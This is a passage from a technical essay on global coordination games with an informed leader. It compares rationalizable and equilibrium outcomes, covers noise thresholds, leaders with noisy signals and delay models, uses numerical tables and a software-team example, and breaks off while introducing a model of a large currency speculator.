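The leader's fear could prove correct even if the followers are rational. Suppose she acts and a follower with a signal of 0.2 sees it. He assumes that she acts at every positive θ, so seeing her act raises his estimate of θ only to 0.206. He also expects the other follower to hold back on signals up to 0.246, and given his own signal he puts the chance of that at 62%. His expected payoff from joining is 0.206 minus half of 0.62, or about −0.10. He therefore holds back too, even though he is certain that everyone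 would gain if all three acted.

The outcome is not an equilibrium because these beliefs cannot all be correct. The follower assumes that the leader would act even at θ = 0.05, but she would do that only if she expected nearly everyone to join her, which she does not. If he knew that she waits until θ exceeds 0.30, he would raise his estimate to 0.35 on seeing her act and expect to lose less than 0.15 through the other follower's hesitation, so he would join. Each chooses sensibly given a wrong guess about the other, and neither the payoffs nor the signals would correct that guess.

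In most games with strategic complementarities, this gap between equilibrium and rationalizable play cannot arise. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) notes that rationalizable outcomes in such games lie between the two most extreme equilibria, so if there is only one equilibrium, only one outcome is rationalizable. The leader's game has just one equilibrium at every positive level of follower noise, yet below the threshold a range of choices is rationalizable. *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* points out this difference from the standard theory.

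The reason is that a more cautious leader makes her followers bolder, because when she does act, her move is stronger evidence. The other links between the players work in the opposite direction. More cautious followers, for example, make the leader more cautious, as one would expect when people want to match each other. In equilibrium, the leader's effect on her followers removes any hesitation. If equilibrium is not assumed, followers can hold back because they think the leader is bold, and the leader can hold back because she expects them to.

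### The jump at the threshold

One might expect the leader's difficulties to fade gradually as her followers' information gets worse. For two followers, the calculation gives a different pattern.

| Follower noise σ_F | Follower may hold back on signals up to | Leader may hold back for θ up to |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
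| 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0.171 (the threshold) | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 0.20 | No signal | 0 |

At first, more noise makes things slightly worse for the leader. The followers' bound hardly moves, but their signals scatter more widely around θ, so more of them fall below the bound by chance. When θ is 0.27 and σ_F is 0.01, she can expect at least 98% of her followers to join, so acting is safe. When σ_F is 0.1, she can be sure of only 59%, and in the worst case she would lose 0.14 by acting.

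The leader's bound then falls, and at the threshold it jumps from 0.22 to 0. At that level of noise, a follower's estimate of θ equals his expected loss at only one signal, 0.09, and the elimination stops there. With slightly more noise, the estimate exceeds the expected loss at that signal too, so the elimination continues through every lower signal. No follower can then justify holding back, so the leader can safely act at any positive θ.

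When the noise is just above the threshold, the two sides are still almost equal near that signal, so each round of reasoning there lowers the bound only slightly. The leader is then certain to succeed only if people can reason through a great many rounds. When the noise is well above the threshold, the bound falls faster and fewer rounds remove most of the hesitation.

### What followers do if she holds back, and leaders without a cut-off

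If the leader holds back and everyone expects cut-off strategies, no follower will act, however precise the followers' information is. They have lost her contribution of 1/n, and a follower whose signal is at the cut-off expects at least half of the other followers to have lower signals and hold back too. To break even, he would need an estimate of θ of at least (n + 1)/2n, which is more than 1/2. But the leader always acts when θ is above her bound, which is always below 1/2, so θ must be below 1/2 if she holds back. Kyriazis and Lou say that several choices may or may not remain open to followers in this case, but the equation they give for it never has a solution.

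Their worst case leaves out one possibility that the definition of Δ-rationalizability allows. When θ lies between 0 and the leader's bound, both acting and holding back are rationalizable for her, so a follower may suspect that she acts at 0.1 and holds back at 0.28. Action by such a leader is worse news than action by one who acts in both states. If followers may hold such suspicions, their signals must be somewhat noisier before they are sure to copy her. For two followers, the noise threshold rises from 0.171 to about 0.180, and at σ_F = 0.1 the leader's bound rises from 0.30 to 0.31.

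Such suspicions matter more after she has held back. Four followers gain by acting together without her whenever θ is above 0.25. If their information is precise, she may be holding back when θ is 0.35 only because she is afraid of being left alone. Followers who suspect this can reasonably go ahead without her. This cannot happen with two followers, because they gain by acting without her only when θ is above 0.5, and she is certain to act in those states.

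### Very precise information

In the usual global game, a single outcome survives as the errors vanish, a result that *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* calls limit uniqueness. In the leader's game it fails. As σ_F shrinks towards zero, the followers' bound and the leader's bound both approach

(n − 1)/2n,

and for any θ between 0 and this value, the group may act or not. Kyriazis and Lou call this limit multiplicity.

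The value comes from the same argument that gave 1/2 for a group without a leader. When the errors are tiny, a follower with a signal of 0.2 already knows that θ is positive, so the leader's move tells him nothing new and his rank belief goes back to 1/2. The move now helps him only by adding one more person acting. If he is at the cut-off, he counts the leader, who makes up 1/n of the other players, and expects half of the remaining followers to act. The share acting is then 1/n + (n − 1)/2n, or (n + 1)/2n, and he breaks even when θ is (n − 1)/2n.

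That help is small. A group with precise information acts when θ is above 1/2 if it has no leader, and is sure to act when θ is above 1/2 − 1/(2n) if it has one. For the software team, the point at which everyone is certain to switch moves from 6 hours to 5. With 19 followers, the threshold would fall only from 0.50 to 0.47. The leader may still achieve much more, since in equilibrium everyone follows her at any positive θ, but her followers' rationality does not guarantee this.

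Small errors remove some of the ambiguity that exists when followers know θ exactly. With exact knowledge, followers might leave her on her own when θ is anywhere from 0 to (n − 1)/n, which is 2 to 8 hours for the software team. With tiny errors, this range ends at 5 hours, because the usual elimination settles the upper half and has no effect on the lower half.

*Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (2026) describes the usual elimination of strategies as contagion that spreads inwards from players with extreme signals. The paper also reports a theorem by Veiel (2025) that limit uniqueness can fail in two-player games with many actions, because the players' best responses form a cycle and the contagion never ends. Uniqueness fails in the leader's game for a simpler reason. After the leader has acted, no signal is low enough to start contagion from below, so it spreads only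 downwards from the high signals and stops at (n − 1)/2n.

Morris and Yildiz, in *Crises*, also explain limit uniqueness through rank beliefs. As the noise vanishes, every player comes to think that another player's signal is equally likely to be above or below his own, and everyone is certain that the others think so too. In a game with two actions and symmetric payoffs, this leaves only the risk-dominant action. Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, show that near-certainty of this kind about rank beliefs is enough to leave one rationalizable action even outside the standard models.

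In the leader's game, the first half of this explanation holds for a follower with a signal of 0.2 and very small errors, because his own rank belief is almost exactly 1/2, but the second half fails. His reasoning about what others think about others eventually reaches followers with signals around zero or below. Having seen the leader act, those followers know that their signals came out too low and that most of their colleagues probably saw something better. They may therefore join, which means the followers just above them may join too, and so on up to him. In an ordinary global game he would have to hold back, which is the risk-dominant choice at 0.2. Here both he and the leader can justify either choice.

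## How serious the failure is when goals are shared

Kyriazis and Lou conclude that well-informed followers can defeat a leader who wants exactly what they want. Their argument has four premises.

1. The leader knows the state, and everyone has the same payoffs.
2. If followers' signals are precise enough, a follower who sees her act can still justify holding back.
3. A leader who expects such hesitation can justify holding back herself, in states where everyone would gain by acting.
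4. If rational players can justify a choice, a group has to reckon with it.

The leader's knowledge and the shared payoffs are assumptions of the model. The hesitation on both sides follows mathematically from the elimination of strategies. But the seriousness of the failure depends mostly on the last premise, which is a judgement about what to expect of rational people and which no theorem supports.

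### Every equilibrium is efficient

The main objection is that equilibrium analysis gives the opposite answer. Kyriazis and Lou themselves prove that, at every positive level of follower noise, the only equilibrium in cut-off strategies is the efficient one. Better-informed followers therefore do no harm if the players use cut-offs and predict one another correctly. Failure requires either an equilibrium without cut-offs or players whose beliefs about one another do not match.

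Kyriazis and Lou leave open whether equilibria without cut-offs exist, but such equilibria can exist in similar games. Shadmehr and Bernhardt construct one in *Monotone and Bounded Interval Equilibria in a Coordination Game with Information Aggregation*, for two investors who have no leader. Each investor's signal is the state plus an error, and both the state and the errors are standard normal. In their example, each invests if his signal is between −5 and 0 or above 5, but not if it is between 0 and 5. An investor with a signal of 2 expects the other's signal to be around 1, where the other would not invest, so he does not invest either. An investor with a signal of −2 expects the other's to be around −1, where the other would invest, so he invests too. The better signal leads to less investment because each investor correctly expects the other to follow the same strategy.

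The leader's game has no inefficient equilibria, because in equilibrium a follower's payoff from joining is at least as high as the leader's payoff from acting. Failure can therefore come only from mismatched beliefs.

### Which belief has to be wrong

The same comparison shows that a follower can hold back only if he thinks the leader has overestimated how many of his colleagues will follow her. If he shared her forecast, her willingness to act would be reason enough for him to join.

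In the earlier example with two followers and σ_F at 0.1, the follower with a signal of 0.2 thinks the leader is overconfident because he believes she acts at every positive θ. In fact she is cautious, because she too expects the hesitation.

The followers can be right about one another. When each joins only on signals above 0.25, each is making his best choice given what the other does and their shared belief that the leader acts at every positive θ. Kyriazis and Lou note that this is an equilibrium of the followers' part of the game, though not of the whole game. If the leader predicts the followers correctly, the only mistake anyone makes is the followers' belief about her cut-off.

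How large must that mistake be? Suppose the followers predict one another correctly and all believe that the leader acts when θ is above c. A follower whose signal is at the cut-off x then breaks even when

c + σ_F (y + φ(y)/Φ(y)) = ((n − 1)/2n) Φ(y), where y = (x − c)/σ_F.

If c is too high, the left-hand side is larger at every y and all the followers join. The table gives the highest c at which two followers can still hesitate, and the point from which the leader would act at that c if she predicted them correctly.

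| Follower noise σ_F | Highest cut-off they can credit her with and still hesitate | Her actual cut-off in that case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

With σ_F at 0.1, the failure occurs only if the followers believe the leader would act at 0.08 or below when she is waiting for 0.25. A group that knew its leader at all well would be unlikely to misjudge her by 0.17 or more. With σ_F at 0.01, a misjudgement of 0.03 is enough. More precise information therefore makes the group more fragile, even though it leaves the equilibrium unchanged.

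The mistake can also be the leader's. Suppose the followers would all copy her whatever the signal, but she thinks they would hesitate. At θ = 0.2 she holds back, and everyone loses 0.2 through her mistake alone. The title *It's Not Always the Leader's Fault* is accurate, but we cannot use the paper's theorem to determine who is at fault in a given failure.

If the group plays repeatedly and learns θ after each round, it would correct these two mistakes at different speeds. Followers who thought their leader acted at every positive θ will soon see her hold back at 0.2. Once they raise their estimate of her cut-off far enough, all of them join. A leader who is wrong about her followers may take much longer to find out. If signals are very precise and she acts only above 0.25, nearly everybody joins her each time, as she expected, so she never learns that they would also have joined her at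 0.2.

### Why Kyriazis and Lou do not assume equilibrium

Kyriazis and Lou defend rationalizability as the best available bound on equilibrium outcomes. Economists can usually show that a game with signalling has one equilibrium in cut-off strategies, but other equilibria are hard to find or rule out. If only one outcome is rationalizable, no other equilibrium of any form can exist.

That is a good reason to trust the result in *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* when followers are poorly informed, but a weaker reason to worry when they are well informed, because the bound is loose there. The payoff comparison shows that no further equilibria exist, although the paper takes the existence of several rationalizable choices as a sign that they might. The warning about well-informed followers therefore depends on the claim that real players may hold beliefs that are inconsistent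 with one another.

There is a fair case for that claim. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* argues that equilibrium is badly suited to studying uncertainty about others' behaviour, because players usually need to know what others do in order to respond optimally. Game theorists have often dealt with this by adding private information, so that a player knows how others would respond to each signal but not which signal they have. In the leader's game the followers already have private signals, but equilibrium still assumes that they know exactly how she responds to each θ. A newly formed team, or a crowd watching a stranger step forward, has no obvious way to know this.

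Two other definitions of rationalizability give the same answer. Interim correlated rationalizability lets a player believe in any correlation between the state and other players' actions, and interim sequential rationalizability extends this idea to games with several stages. Kyriazis and Lou explain that both agree with Δ-rationalizability here because the paper restricts beliefs only through the signals, which both definitions also take as given.

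This agreement shows that the result does not depend on a technicality. It adds little support for the last premise, since all three definitions allow players to be wrong about one another. Nor do the definitions measure how likely a choice is. For two followers with σ_F at 0.1 and θ at 0.2, it is rationalizable for the leader to hold back, but also for her to act and both followers to join. Kyriazis and Lou have shown that the leader is not guaranteed to succeed. Their statement that followers may "coordinate against her" describes one possibility among several. That possibility matters when planning for the worst case, but predicting what a typical group does would require evidence about what people in such groups believe.

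### A leader who can predict her followers

In *Peer-Confirming Equilibrium*, Lipnowski and Sadler (2019) propose a standard between equilibrium and rationalizability, based on the observation that people predict those close to them better than they predict strangers. A network records who knows whom. Linked players predict each other's strategies correctly, but players without a link may be wrong about each other. Everyone believes that all players are rational and right about their own neighbours.

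The natural network for a leader is a star, in which she is linked to each follower and the followers are not linked to one another. Kyriazis and Lou report Lipnowski and Sadler's finding that imitating the leader may then be the only possible outcome, because nothing the followers see could contradict the belief that she is rational. Kyriazis and Lou present their own noise threshold as the condition under which rationalizable play also leads to imitation.

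Applied to the leader's game, the star network gives a stronger result, because followers imitate the leader below the threshold too. Suppose a follower has no idea what his colleagues will do, but knows that the leader predicts them correctly. When she acts, he can infer that θ and the support she expects are together high enough to make acting worthwhile. He also has her support, so his payoff from joining is at least as high as hers from acting. He therefore joins whatever his signal and whatever the level of noise. The followers don't need to know one another or her cut-off, as long as they trust her forecast of the group.

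This narrows down where the failure could occur. A manager who has worked with each member of her team for years can probably predict them, and they know she can. The first person to step out of a crowd can't predict the others, who may reasonably suspect that she has misjudged them. Lipnowski and Sadler similarly use their concept to identify possible sources of miscoordination in protests and coups.

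They also find that extra links always narrow the set of possible outcomes when everyone moves at once, but may widen it when some players move first. The leader's game with a known state suggests how the widening could happen. Suppose θ is 0.3 and the leader acts. If the followers know that none of them would join her, they can only think she made a mistake, and they have no reason to change their minds. If they are less sure about one another, each can suppose that she acted because the others will join. Private errors about θ remove this difficulty, because every follower then thinks θ might be high enough for her to act whether or not anyone joins.

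### Too little action, not too much

Kyriazis and Lou also claim that the opposite failure can occur, in which the leader correctly holds back when θ is negative but well-informed followers, unsure why she did so, act without her. Their equations rule this out as long as everyone expects cut-off strategies. A follower at the cut-off for acting without the leader would need an estimate of θ above 1/2, and the leader never holds back when θ is that high.

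The leader always acts when θ is at least 1/2. The proof starts at the followers' upper bound, where a follower's estimate of θ after seeing her act equals the loss he expects from others' hesitation, which is less than (n − 1)/2n. Her action has raised his estimate above his signal, so his signal at the bound must be less than (n − 1)/2n, and hence less than 1/2. If θ is exactly 1/2, each follower has a better than even chance of a signal above that bound, so the leader expects more than half of them to join. Acting then gives her more than 1/2 + 1/2 − 1 = 0, so she acts at 1/2 and at every higher state.

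Kyriazis and Lou find that, in the limit as the errors vanish, no follower acts after the leader has held back. This result does not fit their remarks about followers acting wrongly.

The group may therefore miss an opportunity, but it does not take on a bad project that its leader has declined.

There is an exception if followers suspect that the leader does not use a cut-off. If four followers with precise signals all go ahead without her when θ is 0.35, each gains 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10, so they recover part of what they would have lost through her caution. If only one goes ahead, he loses 0.65. Even then, a follower acts only if he expects θ to exceed 1/n, the contribution that the leader has withheld. When θ is below zero, he would expect this only after a very misleading signal, which is rare when information is precise.

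One-sidedness also depends on the leader knowing θ exactly. If she might have misread θ, a follower with a high enough signal will act even though the leader has not.

### The size of the loss

When the followers' signals are very precise, the leader can justify holding back for θ up to (n − 1)/2n. Joint action is worth least in these states, so the width of the range overstates the damage. If every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a group that fails to act below b loses a fraction b² of the total gains it could have made between 0 and 1. The table covers the case where the leader holds back whenever she can justify it and the followers join whenever she acts.

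| Group, with very precise signals | Acts only when θ is above | Share of possible gains lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leader and 2 followers | 0.25 | 6% |
| Leader and 4 followers | 0.375 | 14% |
| Leader and 19 followers | 0.47 | 22% |
| Leader and very many followers | 0.50 | 25% |
| No leader | 0.50 | 25% |

A small group keeps most of the benefit of having a leader even if she is as timid as a rational leader can be. In a very large group with precise signals, the worst case is the same as having no leader.

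Somewhat noisier signals make the worst case a little worse. For two followers with σ_F = 0.1, the leader's bound is 0.30 and the loss is about 9%. But the bound stays below 1/2 at every level of noise, so she always acts in some states where a leaderless group with precise signals would not.

The group loses more when a leader acts and nobody follows than when she holds back. Suppose the software team's members have precise estimates and switching saves 4 hours without help from colleagues. If the leader stays put, each of the five misses a gain of 2 hours, or 10 hours in all. If she switches because she expects support and nobody joins her, she also loses 6 hours, for a total shortfall of 16 hours. Without a leader, everyone would have stayed put and the group would have been 6 hours better off. This outcome is rationalizable, although Kyriazis and Lou write that a leader's presence is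 always helpful.

### Keeping followers uninformed

Kyriazis and Lou write that if followers were "kept in the dark", the efficient outcome would be the only rationalizable one. This suggests that an organisation should give its information to the leader and withhold it from everyone else. The advice has some merit in the model, where followers lose nothing by being uninformed because the leader already knows θ and they can copy her. Withholding information also secures success without anyone having to guess correctly what the others will do.

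Kyriazis and Lou warn that the case for centralising information holds only within their framework, and say that a leader may often want to learn from her followers. They leave the question of when dispersed information is worth having, despite its effect on coordination, to future research.

The model omits that trade-off because it assumes followers' knowledge has no value. If the leader could be wrong, their knowledge would be quite valuable. Four followers whose independent errors each have a standard deviation of 0.1 could pool their signals and estimate θ with a standard error of only 0.05. Keeping them ignorant prevents this and also removes a check on the leader. Suppose she switches the software team when the true saving is 0 hours, either by mistake or because she benefits otherwise. If all five switch, each loses 2 hours. Followers whose estimates are routinely off by 2 hours or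 more are unlikely to notice that the switch saves nothing.

Partial secrecy doesn't work either. An organisation would have to keep its members very badly informed to gain anything, and if it misjudged how little they must know, it would have both poorer information and a more hesitant leader.

Since mismatched beliefs cause the failure, the group could try to correct those beliefs without changing anyone's information. With the four software followers whose errors are 0.8 hours, the leader can justify waiting until the saving reaches about 5.2 hours. If they know that she switches whenever the saving is above 3.6 hours, her move is convincing enough for all of them to follow, whatever their own signals. Measured as before, the team then loses about 4% of the possible gains, compared with 16% if she waits for 5.2 hours. But once everyone follows her, she will want to switch at 3 hours too,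 and her followers may expect this, so a reputation for waiting until 3.6 hours helps only if she keeps to it.

Kyriazis and Lou ask whether a team would choose to have a single informed member if information were costly. Followers who expect to copy the leader have no reason to pay for signals they will ignore, so they may choose to stay uninformed. Followers who fear that their colleagues will hesitate do have a reason to pay, because a better signal helps them decide whether joining the leader is safe. If enough of them pay, their information may become precise enough to make that hesitation reasonable.

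## Leaders who are unsure, and several early movers

A leader who knows θ exactly is rare. A manager or an investor usually has only an estimate, though perhaps a better one than her followers have. Kyriazis and Lou allow for this by giving the leader a signal of her own,

x_L = θ + σ_Lε_L,

where σ_L, the leader noise, sets the size of her error. The payoffs, the followers' signals and the order of moves stay the same.

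### What a fallible leader's move tells her followers

If the leader can be mistaken, her decision to act no longer proves that θ is positive. Suppose a follower with signal x thinks she acts when x_L is above z. He now weights each value of θ by the chance that she would have acted there, which gives the density

φ((θ − x)/σ_F) Φ((θ − z)/σ_L) / [σ_F Φ((x − z)/σ)], where σ² = σ_F² + σ_L².

When the leader knew θ, the factor Φ((θ − z)/σ_L) was 1 for θ above z and 0 for θ below it. When she is unsure of θ, the factor is positive everywhere, so the follower cannot rule out any state. His estimate of θ becomes x + (σ_F²/σ) λ((x − z)/σ).

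Suppose a follower has a signal of −0.3, with σ_F = 0.1, and thinks the leader's cut-off is 0. If the leader knew θ, seeing her act would raise his estimate of θ to 0.03. If her errors are as large as his, he infers that her signal was probably just above zero and roughly averages it with his own, so his estimate rises only to −0.12. Because this estimate is negative, he expects to lose by joining even if everyone else joins.

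This restores the dominance regions on both sides. After the leader acts, a follower with a low enough signal holds back whatever the others do. After the leader holds back, a follower with a high enough signal acts whatever the others do, because he thinks she misread the state. In the example, his signal would have to be about 2.

The leader's uncertainty also removes the payoff comparison that made the efficient equilibrium the only one, because a follower may now think that the leader was too optimistic.

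### The equilibrium with an unsure leader

*The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* proves that the game still has exactly one equilibrium in cut-off strategies. Let followers join the leader on signals above k, and let y = (k − z)/σ. The leader breaks even at z = Φ(y), as before, but with σ in place of σ_F. A follower at the cut-off breaks even when

k + (σ_F²/σ) λ(y) = ((n − 1)/n) R(y), where R(y) = 1/2 − T(y, α)/Φ(y).

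R is his conditional rank belief, T is Owen's T-function (a standard integral for pairs of normal variables), and α = σ_F/√(2σ_L² + σ_F²). The formula is easy to check when all errors are the same size and k equals z. The signals of the leader, the follower and a colleague are then equally likely to fall in any order. Given that the leader's signal is above the follower's, the colleague's is the lowest of the three with probability 1/3, which matches the formula's value for R(0).

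With four followers and all errors at 0.1, the leader acts on signals above 0.18, and followers join her on signals above 0.05. For the software team, these cut-offs correspond to savings of about 3.5 and 2.4 hours, compared with 6 hours without a leader. A leader who knows no more than anyone else therefore still helps a great deal by moving first.

When all the errors are tiny, z and k are equal, and their value depends only on the relative size of the two noise levels. Solving the equations for four followers gives the following.

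| Follower noise divided by leader noise | Group acts when θ is above | In hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.375 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 2.2 |
| Very large | 0 | 2.0 |

Kyriazis and Lou correctly conclude that full efficiency requires a leader who is arbitrarily better informed than her followers. But when errors are small, a leader who is only twice as precise comes very close to it. When errors are larger, her mistakes also hurt the group, because she sometimes acts when θ is negative.

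### How many outcomes are rationalizable

Kyriazis and Lou do not assume equilibrium, and their result is similar to the one for a perfectly informed leader. They hold the ratio σ_F/σ_L fixed and find that only one outcome is rationalizable when there is enough noise, but that several outcomes are rationalizable as both errors shrink towards zero.

Suppose a leader and her four followers all receive signals with tiny errors. As before, a bold leader's move is less convincing than a cautious one's. If a follower with a signal of 0.2 sees her act, he can hold back if he thinks she acts on any signal above 0, but he joins if he thinks she waits for a signal of 0.3.

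Both beliefs survive the elimination. In the limit, the leader can justify either choice on any signal between 0 and (n − 1)/2n, the same range as when she knows θ. The problem therefore does not depend on the missing dominance region. Elimination now starts from low signals, but it soon stops. With equal errors, a follower can justify joining on signals as low as −0.375 by supposing that the leader waits for a signal of 0.375 and that θ lies halfway between the two signals.

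*The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* proposes a test of whether there is enough noise. For each cut-off the leader might use, there should be only one signal at which a follower breaks even, given that the other followers use that signal as their cut-off. With four followers, noise levels of 0.05 for the leader and 0.07 for the followers fail the test, while levels of 0.2 and 0.25 pass.

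The test is too weak because the leader and her followers can still misjudge one another. In the case that passes, followers who think the leader acts on signals above 0.02 can justify holding back on signals up to 0.20. A leader who expects that can justify waiting for a signal of 0.34. Followers who think she waits for 0.34 can justify joining on signals down to −0.63, and a leader who expects that acts above 0.02. Because these beliefs support one another, the elimination never removes them, and the leader may either act or wait on signals between 0.02 and 0.34. The 2023 revision correctly claims only that some level of noise is sufficient for each ratio. For a leader and four followers with equal errors, noise of 0.2 is too little and 0.25 is enough.

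Kyriazis and Lou stress that a leader who is better informed than her followers is neither necessary nor sufficient for a single outcome. It is not sufficient because at 0.05 and 0.07 she is better informed, yet several outcomes survive. It is not necessary because only one outcome survives at 0.25 for everyone, where she has no advantage.

The leader can even be much worse informed than her followers. Suppose σ_L is 0.1 and four followers know θ almost exactly. They learn nothing from her move and count it only as one more person acting. They join her when θ is above 0.375 and act without her when it is above 0.625. She anticipates this and acts when her signal is above 0.40. The outcome is unique, but the group misses many opportunities.

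The limiting cases are as follows.

| Errors | Rationalizable outcomes | Leader's cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Leader exact, follower noise above σ̂_F | One | 0 (efficient) |
| Leader exact, follower noise shrinking to 0 | Several | Anywhere from 0 to (n − 1)/2n |
| Both shrinking to 0 at a fixed ratio | Several | Anywhere from 0 to (n − 1)/2n |
| Both shrinking to 0, follower noise far faster | One | (n − 1)/2n |
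| Followers exact, leader noise shrinking to 0 | Several | Anywhere from 0 to (n − 1)/n |

The first row is also the limit for a leader whose errors shrink to zero while her followers' information stays poor.

For the fourth row, Kyriazis and Lou require only that σ_F/σ_L goes to zero, but σ_F must also become small compared with σ_L². Suppose σ_L is 0.001 and σ_F is 0.0001, so followers' signals have a tenth as much noise as the leader's. A follower has a signal of 0.2 and thinks the leader acts only if her signal is above 0.3. When she acts, he raises his estimate of θ by only 0.001. But that is ten times σ_F, so he still concludes that almost all other followers have higher signals than he does, and several outcomes remain possible.

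### When everyone may wait

These models require one person to go first, but often anyone can act early or wait to see how many others act. Dasgupta (2007), in *Coordination and delay in global games*, gives every member of a very large group this choice. Those who wait get better information but a lower payoff. The formulas here come from the working paper, Dasgupta (2001), *Coordination, Learning, and Delay*.

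The payoffs differ from those in the leader's game. A project succeeds if the share of people who invest is at least 1 − θ. Investing costs c. Success pays 1 to those who invested early and 1 − d to those who invested late, where d is the cost of delay. Failure pays nothing. People who wait see the share of early investors with a small private error. *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* notes that without this error, the share of early investors in such a large group would reveal θ to everyone and bring back several equilibria.

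When all errors are small, the threshold follows from two comparisons. Someone who thinks the project will succeed with probability P gets P − c on average by investing now. If he waits, he will know almost exactly whether it will succeed, and gets P(1 − d − c). The two are equal at P = c/(c + d). Someone who has waited invests if he thinks success is more likely than c/(1 − d). At the state where the project only just succeeds, these two numbers are also the share who do not invest early and the share of those who then do not invest late. Multiplying them gives the share who never invest, which at that state must equal θ:

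θ* = c² / ((c + d)(1 − d)).

With c = 0.3 and d = 0.35, about 54% invest early and another 25% late, so the project succeeds when θ is above 0.21. If everyone had to decide at the start, the threshold would be 0.30.

Requiring half the group to decide early and the other half late does not bring this benefit, and it raises the threshold to 0.38. Anyone in the early half who declines cannot invest later, whereas with free timing he could still join after seeing others invest.

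Delay has to cost something, but not too much. Nearly everyone waits if the cost is close to zero, and those who wait never invest if it is very high. With small errors, the best cost is d = (1 − c)/2, halfway between 0 and 1 − c. With large errors, people gain more from better information, and the lowest possible cost can be best. Dasgupta also shows that too few people invest early in equilibrium, so a planner who could lower both cut-offs would do better.

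In this model, the early investors inform the rest as a group. Each person is too small to influence anyone alone, and invests early only because he is optimistic, so nobody is a leader in the earlier sense.

### When early movers reveal the state

*Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games* (Park, Touri and Vasconcelos, 2026) studies delay with payoffs like those in the leader's game. In the paper, θ measures the difficulty of a task, so a high value discourages action. If θ instead stands for one minus the difficulty, the payoff from acting is the familiar θ + A − 1. Those who act late receive this payoff multiplied by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1.

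In an infinitely large group, people who wait learn the state exactly from the share who act early. If everyone with a signal above t acts early, that share is s = Φ((θ − t)/σ_F), so θ = t + σ_FΦ⁻¹(s). With t = 0.5 and σ_F = 0.1, an early share of 16% means that θ is 0.4. Each early mover has only a rough idea of θ, but the errors average out when the group is large enough. In a small group they don't fully average out, so some doubt about θ remains.

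Those who waited now face a coordination game in which the state, θ, is known. Suppose θ is 0.3 and 40% have already acted. Before discounting, each of the rest gains 0.3 if they all join, but anyone who joins alone loses 0.3. Park and colleagues assume that late movers pick the better equilibrium, so they all join whenever θ is positive.

Much of the result depends on this assumption. As the errors shrink, the cut-off for acting early falls to 0, compared with 1/2 when everyone must choose at once. People are willing to act early because they are sure that anyone who waits will join later. The option to wait therefore secures the efficient outcome, even though hardly anyone waits. But if people reliably picked the better equilibrium when they knew the state, a group that knew the state would have no coordination problem in the first place. The model shows how early movers can supply information,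 but it does not establish whether that information would be enough to make the others join.

Even with the assumption, the option to delay can do harm. Park and colleagues prove that it raises average payoffs if the errors are small enough for a given δ, or if δ is small enough for given errors. Between these cases it can lower them. In their model θ averages 1, so people with very poor signals nearly all act immediately and gain about 1 on average. If almost everyone waited, learned θ and acted only when it was positive, they would gain 1.08 on average before discounting, but only 0.87 after discounting with δ at 0.8.

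A very low δ helps here, while a very high cost of delay did not help in Dasgupta's model, because delay reduces different things in the two models. Dasgupta's late investors pay the full cost c for a smaller reward, so a high cost of delay deters them. Park and colleagues scale down the whole payoff, including costs, so late movers still join for a tiny gain, and their support is worth just as much to early movers.

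Two other papers find that time can help people coordinate without relying on early movers to reveal the state. Dasgupta, Steiner and Stewart let people learn individually over time, and find that they very probably coordinate whenever investing is efficient, with delays that disappear as signals become precise. Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger (2020) point out in *Coordination via Delay* that waiting can itself be a signal, because someone who does not take the safe option at once probably means to try for the better joint outcome.

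### Who becomes the leader

If anyone may go first, the person who does is likely to be the most optimistic, but not necessarily the best informed. In *Experiments on the Emergence of Leadership in Teams*, Abe, Kobayashi and Suehiro (2010) observed in the laboratory that the person who expected the team to be more productive led and the other followed. Such optimism is partly luck, since the highest of five equally precise signals, for example, overstates θ by about 1.2 standard deviations on average. Followers should therefore discount the enthusiasm of a self-appointed leader more than that of an appointed one.

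A group may also choose its leaders. Komai and Stegeman find that appointing several can restore credibility when followers would ignore just one. Their setting includes free riding, and the earlier shared-project example suggests how this could work. With 20 members, a single leader contributed whenever each contribution saved each person more than half an hour, a threshold too low for her contribution to persuade anyone. Suppose instead that 12 people know the project's worth, and the other eight contribute only if all 12 do. A leader who drops out now keeps the benefit of 11 other contributions, so she contributes only when each contribution saves each person more than 1.1 hours. Seeing all 12 contribute raises a follower's estimate of that saving to just over 10 hours, enough for him to contribute.

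Komai and Stegeman also find that a leader often emerges on her own when people can pay privately for information. Kyriazis and Lou leave open whether this would happen in their game.

A simple case suggests that it might, but not reliably. Suppose the software team knows only that θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The team can then expect no gain from switching. If one member learns θ and the others copy her, each gains 0.25 on average, or 2 hours. Once she is informed, nobody else has a reason to learn θ, so the team ends up with a single leader if learning it takes less than 2 hours. But each member would rather that someone else did it. If it takes between 2 and 10 hours, nobody will spend that time alone, although the five together would gain 10 hours. Free riding therefore affects the decision to become informed, even though Kyriazis and Lou removed it from the decision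 to act.

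## Large speculators and revolutionary vanguards as leaders

In Kyriazis and Lou's game, the leader knows more than her followers and they see what she does, but her action counts for no more than anyone else's. Leaders outside the model do not always have this combination of size, information and visibility. For example, a hedge fund with enough money to destabilise a currency may keep its trades secret, and a well-known investor with little money may have a large audience.

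*Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) separates the three. The title refers to the financier George Soros. During the Asian crisis of the late 1990s, he and Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir, argued publicly over whether large traders cause currency crises.

### One large trader and many small ones

A large trader controls a share w of the money available for an attack on a currency peg, and a very large number of small traders control the rest. In the paper θ measures the strength of the peg. If θ instead stands for one minus that strength, a high θ favours acting, as before, and the peg falls when

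θ + A ≥ 1,

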